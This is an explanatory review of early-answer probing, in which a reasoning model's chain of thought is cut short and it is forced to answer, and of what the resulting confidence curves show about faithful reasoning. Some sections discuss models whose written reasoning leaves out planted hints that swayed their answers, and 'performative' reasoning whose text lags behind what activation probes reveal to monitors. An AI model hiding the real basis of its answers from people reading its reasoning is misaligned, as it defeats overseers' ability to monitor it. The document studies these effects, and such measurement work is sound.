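# Early-answer probing of reasoning models: reading a predicted answer from a truncated chain of thought

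## How an early answer is read from an unfinished reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called its reasoning trace, before it replies. In most models, one special marker starts the trace and another ends it, and the reply to the user comes after the end marker. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and counted about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on grade-school arithmetic, and nearly 14,000 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

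Early-answer probing tests what a reasoning model would answer if it were stopped partway through its reasoning. A researcher cuts the trace off at some point, closes the thinking block, adds a short cue such as "the final answer is", and reads what the model writes next. The part of the trace that remains is the prefix, and the reply to the cue is the early answer. Many papers call this procedure forced answering. Repeating it at many points gives a confidence curve, which plots the probability of an answer against how much of the trace the model has been given. Researchers have used these curves to judge when a model has settled on its answer, whether the rest of the trace matters, and when generation could stop to save tokens (an early exit). The technique goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to a model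 that wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question.

Suppose a user asks how many minutes there are in three and a half days, and the model writes: "A day has 24 hours. So three and a half days is 84 hours. 84 times 60 is 5,040. Let me check: three days is 4,320 minutes and half a day is 720, which makes 5,040 again." Cutting the trace after its second sentence leaves a prefix that contains 84 but not 5,040. If cued to answer there, the model might give 5,040, if it can do the last multiplication in one step, or it might give 84, the most recent number in the prefix. If the cut comes one sentence later, the model will almost certainly give 5,040, and the check at the end will seem to have added nothing.

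### Building the probe

Probing starts with a complete trace. The researcher lets the model answer as usual, saves the text and does not change it afterwards, so that every point on the curve belongs to the same piece of reasoning. Because models sample their words at random, another run on the same question would produce a different trace with its own curve. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 traces per question from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and eight from each of two other open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They saved the traces as token IDs rather than plain text. This preserves the end-of-thinking marker, which shows whether a trace ended naturally or reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

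Studies differ in where they cut the trace. Scalena and colleagues cut at the end of every sentence. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, split traces at paragraph breaks and grouped the results into bins of 5% of the trace. Yang and colleagues cut wherever the model writes a word such as "Wait", which they take to mark a switch from one line of thought to the next. Cutting at fixed fractions makes traces of different lengths easy to average, but it requires a finished trace because the position of each cut depends on the total length. A method that has to stop a model while it is still writing must therefore cut at a point it can detect as the text appears, such as a sentence end or a fixed count of tokens. The spacing of the cuts also limits how precisely a change in the early answer can be located. If the answer changes in the middle of a long sentence, a curve with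 one reading per sentence will place the change at the end of that sentence.

After the prefix, the researcher adds the closing marker, the token or tokens that end the thinking block. Qwen3 uses a single closing tag. gpt-oss writes its reasoning to a channel named "analysis" and its reply to one named "final", so the researcher has to write the switch between the two. Most models then behave as if the thinking were over, though Yang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after the marker.

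The cue comes last and brings the model to the point where the next token should be the answer. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Scalena and colleagues used "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a LaTeX box, the usual wrapper for answers to mathematics problems. Boppana and colleagues had asked DeepSeek-R1 from the start to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with a field named "answer". Their cue is the beginning of that reply, up to the quotation mark just before the answer letter. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a similar JSON cue for multiple-choice questions and opened a box for numbers. In a task where the model had to pick a software tool, they wrote the start of a tool call, up to where the tool's name goes.

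The whole input at cut $i$ is then

$$X_i = Q + R_i + E + C$$

where $Q$ is the prompt (with the marker that opens the thinking), $R_i$ the prefix up to the $i$-th cut, $E$ the closing marker and $C$ the cue, and the plus sign joins pieces of text. For a trace with $n$ sentences, $i$ runs from 0, where the prefix is empty, to $n$, where it is the entire trace. That makes $n+1$ inputs per trace, which is cheap if the model has to produce a single letter and much less so if it has to write out a computer program each time.

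The model continues each input, and the researcher records what it writes. Scalena and colleagues took the most probable token at every step, up to 64 tokens, and used software to check whether answers were equivalent, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same answer. They compared each early answer with the model's own final answer, not the correct one, so the resulting curve shows how the model converges on its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Some answers, such as search queries, are harder to match. Datta and colleagues had Qwen3 models write search queries, turned each query into a vector, and treated two queries as equal if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9.

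The researcher discards each probe and its answer instead of adding them to the trace, so the model's input at each cut doesn't include its answers from earlier cuts.

### From a reply to a probability

The early answers form a list: 84, 84, 5,040, 5,040. To draw a confidence curve, the researcher also needs a confidence value at each cut, and the several ways to get one can give very different results.

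Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. At every position the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Boppana and colleagues take the logits $z$ of the four option letters at the position after the cue and apply the softmax function to them:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 12.76. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, so option A looks like a moderate favourite.

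But this calculation ignores every token that is not one of the four letters. If the letters together hold only 4% of the model's full probability, option A has a probability of 0.04 × 0.58, or about 0.023. The model was then far more likely to write something else, perhaps a line break or a word that resumes the reasoning. Both numbers are correct, but 0.58 is the probability of A given that the model writes one of the four letters. Without knowing how likely the model was to write a letter at all, a reader can't tell whether 0.58 reflects a real preference. Boppana and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the cues that most often made the model answer immediately with a letter. They also recorded a letter's logit only when the letter was among the 20 most likely tokens. If a missing letter is simply left out of the sum, the probabilities of the remaining letters rise. In the example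 above, leaving out D would raise A from 0.58 to 0.63.

Answers of more than one token need another formula. The probability of the complete answer $a_1 \dots a_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

$$P(a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid X_i, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This is the exact probability of that string, but it shrinks with length. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, gets a product of only 0.36. Yang and colleagues correct for length by taking the $n$-th root, which gives a per-token average:

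$$G = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t \right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the most likely token at step $t$, which is also the token the model writes. $G$ is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so its logarithm is the average log-probability per token.

The correction can hide the model's uncertainty about its answer. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is 0.19, but the geometric mean is 0.57. Nearly all of the uncertainty is in the first token, where the model chooses between answers, and the other two follow almost automatically. Averaging in those two tokens dilutes the uncertainty, and longer answers dilute it further. If nine tokens at 0.99 follow a first token at 0.2, the geometric mean reaches 0.84, although the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.18. (Some descriptions of the method refer to a "mean" confidence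 without specifying which mean; the arithmetic mean of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.99 would be even higher, at 0.71.) Yang and colleagues stop the reasoning when $G$ exceeds 0.95, a threshold that a long, formulaic answer can approach more easily than a short one with the same uncertainty at its start.

Scalena and colleagues take their confidence from the answer's first token alone, but different answers can begin with the same token. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's final answer was 49, which the model writes as a "4" followed by a "9", but at earlier cuts it was producing 420, 406, 40 and 44. A high probability for "4" could belong to any of these answers, so the curve may show strong confidence in 49 when the model would answer 420. How often this happens depends on the form of the answers. Scalena and colleagues found such collisions in 11% to 12% of cases on MATH-500, a set of competition problems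 whose answers often contain LaTeX code, and in about 1% or fewer on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where each option has its own letter. The highest rate was 57%, for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on the AIME, because the model tends to write its answer as a sum, such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, whose first number is also one of its intermediate results. Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace with a collision at any cut.

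A different approach is to measure how spread out the model's answers are. Sample several replies to the same cue, count the share $f_a$ that gives each answer $a$, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a f_a \ln f_a$$

If seven of ten replies are 5,040, two are 84 and one is 504, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. Sampling takes more compute than a single pass, so some methods avoid repeated sampling. One method, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) includes in a comparison of early-exit techniques, has the model write one early answer, computes the entropy of its next-token distribution at each token of that answer, and averages the results. The average again mixes the token that decides the answer with the tokens that only complete it. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) reports that the entropy of the single token after the closing marker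 is informative enough, so the model doesn't need to write out an answer. However, entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model favors, so a model that is sure of 84 has the same low entropy as one that is sure of 5,040.

The same ambiguity can affect the probability readouts. A curve can show the probability of whichever answer is most likely at each cut, or of one fixed answer, usually the model's final one. Suppose the model gives 84 a probability of 0.9 at the second cut and 5,040, its final answer, a probability of 0.9 at the third. The curve for the top answer is flat between these cuts, while the curve for the final answer jumps from below 0.1 to 0.9. Scalena and colleagues describe their step confidence in the body of the paper as a proxy for commitment to any answer, but their appendix on collisions treats it as the probability of the final answer's first token. They label each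 cut with its decoded answer as well as its confidence, which removes much of the confusion.

### Why the curve has to start from an empty prefix

The reading at $i = 0$ is the no-reasoning baseline, where the model gets the question, an empty thinking block and the cue. Without this baseline, a high curve is hard to interpret. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.9 after three sentences, those sentences may have led it there, or it may have given B the same probability before any reasoning. Datta and colleagues found an extreme case in their tool-selection task, where Qwen3-4B named the same tool at every cut, from the empty prefix to the end of the trace, in 97.7% of examples. Someone who started measuring at 20% of the trace might have wrongly concluded that the first fifth of the reasoning determined the answer.

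Scalena and colleagues use the baseline to rescale their curves. With $p_0$ for the confidence at the empty prefix and $p_n$ for the confidence after the full trace, they compute

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i - p_0}{p_n - p_0}$$

so that 0 stands for the level without reasoning and 1 for the level with all of it. If the baseline is 0.3 and the full trace brings 0.9, a reading of 0.6 becomes 0.5. They also use the baseline as a filter, and drop any trace where the model already answers correctly from the empty prefix or where reasoning adds less than 0.5 to its confidence in the correct answer. The formula needs something like this, because it becomes unstable when $p_n$ and $p_0$ are close. The price is that the remaining traces all come from problems on which reasoning helped, a bias that Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. Their curves can't show how common it is for reasoning to make no difference.

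### What access the method needs

A researcher needs the raw trace, since a summary would not put the model back in the state it was in. The interface must also let the researcher insert the prefix, the closing marker and the cue into the model's turn as if the model had produced them. The probability readouts also require token probabilities, though a researcher without them could sample many replies and count how often each answer appears. Anyone with enough hardware to run an open-weight model can do all of this.

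Hosted models from the large developers mostly don't expose their raw reasoning traces. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning tokens, and cites safety as the reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its guide for people who host the open-weight gpt-oss models, explains where to find the raw trace and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now. In July 2025, Microsoft also listed token probabilities as unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service.

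With Anthropic's Claude models, the obstacle is a restriction on prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, in October 2025 prefilling was allowed only with extended thinking switched off, which left no trace to truncate. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 states that a request with a prefilled reply returns an error, as it already did with Claude Fable 5.

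Companies that host other developers' models can give more access to the reasoning. In June 2026, for example, Cerebras had a setting that controlled the format of returned reasoning, with a raw option for some models. The raw option supplies the trace, but a researcher would still have to check whether the host accepts a partly written assistant turn.

*Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt;* reports that an open model can stand in for a closed one. The researcher gives the open model the text that the closed model produces, then measures the open model's entropy after the closing marker. This may be good enough for deciding when to stop, but it is much weaker evidence about the closed model, because the probabilities come from a different model, for which the question may be easier or harder. The method also still requires readable reasoning text.

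Early-answer curves therefore come almost entirely from open-weight models. Some of these models are large (Boppana and colleagues worked with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1), but outsiders can't currently use this method to check whether the leading closed models have similar curves.

### Five claims that a curve may have to support

If the early answer at the cut after "So three and a half days is 84 hours" is 5,040 with a probability of 0.9, a reader might draw several conclusions, some better supported than others.

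The most modest interpretation of an early answer is that the model can be made to give it at that point in the trace. The probe measures this, and there is little to dispute apart from the choice of cue and readout. Scalena and colleagues limit their conclusions to the answer the model would commit to if forced at a given step, and note that the cue pushes the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating.

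The claim that the model would also reach 5,040 without the cue is a separate prediction. The direct test is to let the model continue reasoning from the same prefix many times and count how often it reaches each answer. The saved trace is only one such continuation. A model that multiplies 84 by 60 correctly when cued might still make a mistake in a fifth of its longer attempts.

The model has settled on 5,040 only if the early answer stays the same at later cuts and no other answer has a similar probability. A decoded answer alone can't show this, since an answer with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one with 0.99. One confident reading isn't enough either. On problems with numeric answers, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's early answer switched away and came back within three sentences about 3.4 times per trace. Researchers therefore define a settling point, after which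 the early answer no longer changes, but their definitions differ.

An early answer does not show whether the text has already disclosed that answer. The number 5,040 appears nowhere in the prefix, and the model may have derived it from the 84 hours or from the question alone. To test for disclosure, Boppana and colleagues use a text monitor, a second language model that reads only the question and the prefix. They instruct it to say which answer the reasoning points to, not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if there is no clear sign yet. They also train an activation probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations. When the activation probe's prediction or the early answer matches the final answer well before the monitor's reply does, they infer that the model has an answer that its text has not yet revealed. The confidence curve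 alone can't support that inference, because it doesn't measure what a reader could learn from the text.

A flat curve after the settling point shows that the remaining sentences, as the model wrote them, did not change the cued answer. This is weaker than showing that the later text has no effect, because different sentences in the same place might have changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b by altering half of the numbers in the text after their settling point. The model kept its original answer in 72% of runs, so the altered text changed the answer in more than a quarter of them, even though the unaltered text had not. They add that the later text might also calibrate the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions. A probe that reads one answer under one cue would not detect either effect.

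## The first truncation tests, on a 2023 model

Early-answer probing began as a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately a model's written reasoning describes the process that produced its answer. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, suspected that some reasoning is post-hoc, written after the model has its conclusion. Cutting such reasoning short should leave the answer unchanged.

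The 2023 model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned with human feedback. It had no separate thinking block, so its reasoning appeared in the reply itself, after the opening "Let's think step by step". A new user turn then asked for the single most likely answer, and the start of the model's next reply, up to an open bracket, served as the cue. The 2023 numbers therefore come from short, visible explanations, not the much longer traces of reasoning models.

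The questions came from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Three cover school science (the easy and challenge sets of ARC, and OpenBookQA). The others are MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a text), LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) and AQuA (algebra word problems). For each question the researchers sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, 89% of which had three to six sentences. They truncated each piece after every sentence, starting with no reasoning at all, and checked whether the early answer matched the answer given after the full text.

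### The area over the curve

The share of matches at each cut forms a curve that ends at 100%, because the last cut contains the whole text. Lanham and colleagues summarised each curve by the area above it. They computed this area separately for each length of reasoning and then took a weighted average:

$$\text{AOC} = \sum_L w_L \left( 1 - \int_0^1 m_L(f)\, df \right)$$

Here $m_L(f)$ is the share of $L$-sentence traces whose early answer matches the final one when the model is given a fraction $f$ of the sentences, and $w_L$ is the share of traces with that length. Suppose the early answer matches in 50%, 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% of four-sentence traces at the five cuts. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is 0.74 and the area over it is 0.26. A large area over the curve means the answer was still changing late in the text, which the researchers took as a sign of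 less post-hoc reasoning.

| Benchmark | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science benchmarks and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The area had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-largest area, although reasoning added only one percentage point to accuracy, and HellaSwag, where reasoning lowered accuracy, has about the same area as MMLU.

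The realistic maximum for these areas is well below 1. AQuA has five options, so a model that guessed at random until the last of four sentences would still match its final answer 20% of the time at the earlier cuts, giving an area of 0.70. Compared with that figure, 0.44 is a good deal larger than it looks. The end of the curve should also be read with some caution, because the model almost always stated its answer in its closing sentences. Once the prefix includes such a sentence, the model can copy the letter.

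### Larger models and easier sums

To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used only the cut that removes the whole chain of thought, and counted how often this changed the answer. This took much less compute than running every cut, and it was a good predictor of how the benchmarks ranked by area. They ran it on a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than a model of any other size on six. The researchers suspected that the models smaller than this couldn't yet make use of reasoning, since it hardly improved their accuracy.

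They then repeated the comparison on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, so that they could control the difficulty. The two answers agreed more often in larger models and, at a given model size, on easier sums. The researchers concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks. But a larger model can do more of a sum in one step, which alone would produce the same pattern.

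### From a stable answer to unfaithful reasoning

The argument from these curves to unfaithfulness has two steps. First, if the answer no longer changes, the remaining reasoning came after the conclusion was fixed. Second, there is no strong reason to think such post-hoc reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues qualified the second step, writing that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. They also named as a key limitation that they had no separate way of knowing how the model reached its answers.

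The first step is weaker than it looks, because a stable answer has other explanations, such as the question being easy. On ARC (Easy), the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers must agree on at least 92% of the questions. The curve would be close to 100% whether the model worked out every answer in its text or ignored the text.

Chance also produces agreement when there are only four or five options. On AQuA, the answer without reasoning matched the final one in somewhat less than 40% of cases. Suppose the model already had its final answer in a share $s$ of cases and otherwise guessed evenly among the five options. Then 40% agreement means $s + 0.2(1 - s) = 0.4$, so $s = 0.25$. The remaining 15 percentage points, more than a third of the matches, would be due to chance.

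Later text may also check a result that is already right. If a model checks every answer and finds an error in one of every twenty, the other 19 answers stay the same. The curve is flat in those 19 traces, although the model would have corrected an error if there had been one.

In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and computed the same area. It was larger than the truncation area on every benchmark, for example 0.21 against 0.12 on MMLU and 0.07 against 0.02 on ARC (Easy). So the content of a sentence could affect the model's answer even when removing the sentence had not. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the model also wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation will sometimes reach a different answer by chance. The researchers also replaced the reasoning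 with strings of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute with.

### Disguised accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment on three families of open models: Llama 2, Pythia DPO, and FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2. They defined unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This share rose with size among the Llama 2 models, as in the original experiment. The Pythia models showed a similar V shape, but with the lowest point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

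Part of that V came from a preference for particular letters. A weak model that answers A to everything gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it gets the worst possible score. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and measured how often the model picked the same letter as before. They divided the original score by this rate. For the model that always answers A, both numbers are 100%, so the corrected score is 1. A strong model follows the right answer to its new position, so with four options it repeats a letter about a quarter of the time. If its answers with and without reasoning agree on 90% of questions, its corrected score is 3.6.

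After the correction, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, but the score had become closely tied to accuracy. The variance shared by score and accuracy ($R^2$) rose from 0.025 to 0.74. The worked example suggests this is because the corrected score is highest for a model that answers correctly regardless of which letter marks the right choice. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. They suggest that larger models may store in their parameters the facts that a smaller model has to write out.

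### Easy questions and unneeded reasoning

*Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024; conference version in Findings of NAACL 2025) went back to probing after every sentence, on seven open chat models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. It counts a case as early answering only if the most probable option is the same at every cut, from the empty prefix to the end. On MMLU, several models met this strict criterion in nearly half of all cases.

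Accuracy was generally more than 20% higher in those cases than in the ones where the model changed its answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to question difficulty rather than to harm from reasoning. They argue that the model answers easy questions immediately and gets them right, but changes its answer on hard ones. When reasoning did change an answer, it corrected more errors than it introduced. However, the 2024 preprint measures difficulty mainly by the model's own accuracy, so the link between easy questions and correct answers is partly circular. Some independent support comes from a comparison between subjects, in which Llama 2 7B kept a single answer less often in science and mathematics, which tend to need more steps.

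A flat curve therefore suggests that the model didn't need the reasoning for that question, which doesn't make the reasoning a false account. About 20% of the traces with correct answers contained errors in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that confidence often dropped at a wrong step, and trained a decision tree on the shape of the curve to flag suspect traces. Resampling the flagged traces raised accuracy by 13% on average when they counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct.

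### Influence without faithfulness

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared ordinary assistants with models trained to reason, and measured faithfulness independently of the confidence curve. They tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where earlier work had found that reasoning helped little, such as commonsense questions. They also included law-school admission tests and the harder science questions of GPQA. Three models were ordinary instruction-tuned assistants. Two, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, were trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The other three were distilled models, trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

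| Type of model | Share of final answers that differ from the answer before reasoning |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% |
| Reasoning-trained | 24% |
| Distilled | 65% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the reasoning-trained models corrected more wrong answers than the instruction-tuned models did, although the reasoning of both would count as equally post-hoc under the 2023 interpretation. The distilled models' reasoning would count as far less post-hoc, but these models started from much higher entropy, so many of their changes were moves away from an uncertain first guess. Their final accuracy was often no better than that of the instruction-tuned models, which changed their answers far less.

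The confidence curves followed the same division. Instruction-tuned models mostly had flat curves, except on GPQA. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly, while QwQ-32B's confidence moved more even when its answer didn't change. In the distilled models, confidence in the final answer often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. The jump could also occur because the last step states the answer, as the closing sentences did in the 2023 experiments. Their curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

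To test faithfulness separately, they planted hints in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or metadata with an answer field. When the hint changed the model's answer, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. Reasoning that didn't was unfaithful in the sense that it left out something known to have affected the answer.

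In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer often rose during reasoning that never mentioned using the hint. If the hint had settled the answer before any reasoning, those curves should have been flat. With QwQ-32B on GPQA, the reasoning included an explicit mention of the hint's influence, but confidence was high from the start and stayed there. So a trace can move the model towards an answer without mentioning the hint behind it, and even a trace that does mention the hint may have no effect on the answer. This is the clearest evidence against using the curve to judge faithfulness, though it covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, the failure to mention a planted hint.

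### The score that remained in use

The old inference has persisted. In September 2026, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) still cited the 2023 tests as evidence that reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. In January 2026, Mehta (2026) had turned the inference into a binary score in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* A trace scores 1 (faithful) if the model's answer without reasoning differs from its answer with reasoning, and 0 (unfaithful) if the two match. Mehta got the answer without reasoning by asking each question a second time with an instruction to give only the final number, without truncating the reasoning, so the score corresponds only to the empty prefix.

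On 100 grade-school arithmetic problems with one trace each, GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 for "faithfulness", DeepSeek-v3.2 0.44, Claude Opus 4.5 0.27 and Gemini-3-flash 0.26. DeepSeek's score is nearly the same thing as its error rate without reasoning. The model was right 98% of the time with reasoning, so if its answer without reasoning differed on 44% of the problems, that answer was wrong on between 42% and 46% of the full 100.

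Mehta lists three limitations. The score measures whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer, not whether the reasoning caused it, so a trace with logical errors can count as faithful. Asking for only the answer may make the model process the question differently. Outputs from hosted models can also vary between requests, even at temperature zero.

When Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. He attributes the rise to overthinking, but the model writes each trace without seeing the others, so the expected share of mismatches shouldn't depend on the number of traces. A measurement fault is a more likely cause. For example, if some of the short answers failed to arrive or were misread, each would count as a mismatch and raise the score.

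Human judgements also count against the inference that stable answers are a sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic scores with annotators' verdicts on 633 traces from two small open chat models. One score was the average change in the answer probabilities from one prefix to the next. The probabilities changed more in the traces judged unfaithful than in those judged faithful. Given one trace of each kind, picking the one with the smaller change identified the unfaithful trace only 37% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A related score, based on deleting single steps, did slightly worse, at 35%.

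Angdembay and colleagues propose that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when part of its text is missing, whereas a model that only built a justification around a given answer can't. The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and they judged the text without access to the model's internal process, so their verdicts aren't ground truth. But on these traces a stable answer was, if anything, a mild sign of honest reasoning.

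## Early answers compared with activation probes and text monitors

Boppana and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compared early answers with an activation probe and a text monitor at many points along each trace. When the first two methods gave the final answer much earlier than the monitor did, they called the reasoning in between performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided when it is already confident. In a summary on Goodfire's website, they add that the word doesn't imply deception, only a mismatch between the text and the model's apparent internal state.

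The comparison used two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and two benchmarks with four options per question, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. The 5,280 questions kept from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly call for recall. The 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond tend to take several steps to answer. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the model's own final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

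### What each method has to work with

The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the text. The early answer can use everything the model has computed for the question and the prefix, because each token of the cue passes through all of the model's layers. The activation probe has more information than the text monitor but less than the early answer. It receives activations (the numbers that a layer computes for each token) from only one layer, and it has to learn from other traces how those numbers relate to the final answer.

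The simplest activation probe is linear. It multiplies the activations of a single token by learned weights to give each option a score. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, a linear probe had an accuracy of 31.9%, averaged over all positions in the trace, which is not much better than guessing. The attention probe that Boppana and colleagues used instead reached 88.0%, because it can combine information from many tokens. If $h_t$ is the vector of activations at token $t$, it computes

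$$s_t = w_q \cdot h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}, \qquad z = \sum_t \alpha_t W_v h_t$$

The learned vector $w_q$ gives every token a relevance score $s_t$, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. The learned matrix $W_v$ has one row per option, so $W_v h_t$ contains four option scores for each token. The weighted sum of these option scores, $z$, has one logit per option, and another softmax turns the four logits into probabilities.

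Suppose a prefix has three tokens, and only the middle one carries information about the answer. It gives option B a score of 4, and all other option scores are 0. If the relevance scores are 0, 3 and 0, the weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05. Option B then gets a logit of 3.64 and a probability of 0.93. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists simpler ways to combine tokens, such as averaging them or using only the last one. Here, averaging would give B a probability of 0.56, and using only the last token would give it 0.25, the same as every other option. In a trace of several thousand tokens, averaging would dilute the signal much further.

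Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on prefixes of random length, so that it would work anywhere in a trace, and reported the best layer's results. They seem to have chosen both the layer and the training settings by accuracy on the test questions, which makes the 88.0% somewhat too high. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes a model's decision whether to intervene, avoids this problem by choosing the layer using only the training data. But this bias is unlikely to explain the gap of 56 percentage points between the two types of probe.

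The probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels and found that it predicted the final answer no better than chance. This is a weak control because a probe trained on random labels can't learn which activations go with which answer, even if it is capable of computing the answer. Their transfer test is more convincing. Probes trained on MMLU-Redux and applied to GPQA-Diamond without further training had an average accuracy of 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so they had learned something that isn't specific to one set of questions.

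### The performativity rate

On MMLU-Redux, the activation probe and the early answer were far above chance from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor began well behind but caught up. (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also reports that a probe can decode answers before any reasoning.) On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues express this contrast as a performativity rate. They plot each method's accuracy against the position in the trace, smooth the curves with a quadratic fit, and take the slope in each 5% bin. The rate is the average difference in slope between two curves:

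$$R = \left| \Delta A_{\text{early}} - \Delta A_{\text{monitor}} \right|$$

where $\Delta A$ is the average slope of an accuracy curve. The same formula with the activation probe in place of the early answer gives a second rate.

| Model and benchmark | Early answer against monitor | Activation probe against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
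| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

A curve's average slope over a whole trace depends only on its endpoints. With the trace length set to 1, the rate is therefore roughly the change in the gap between the two curves from beginning to end. For R1, the early answer's lead over the monitor shrank by about 50 percentage points on MMLU-Redux and hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond.

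A lead that never shrinks would also give a rate of zero. Suppose the early answer's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% while the monitor's rises from 20% to 60%. The slopes are equal, so the rate is zero, although the early answer is 30 points ahead throughout. Under the informal definition of performativity, which is the gap itself, this would be a severe case. Boppana and colleagues note that the early answer and the activation probe were still ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond, and they base their conclusion on the initial gap as well as the slopes. Even so, the figure of 0.010 shows only that the accuracy of the monitor and the early answer rose at about the same speed, not that the text contained all the information the model had.

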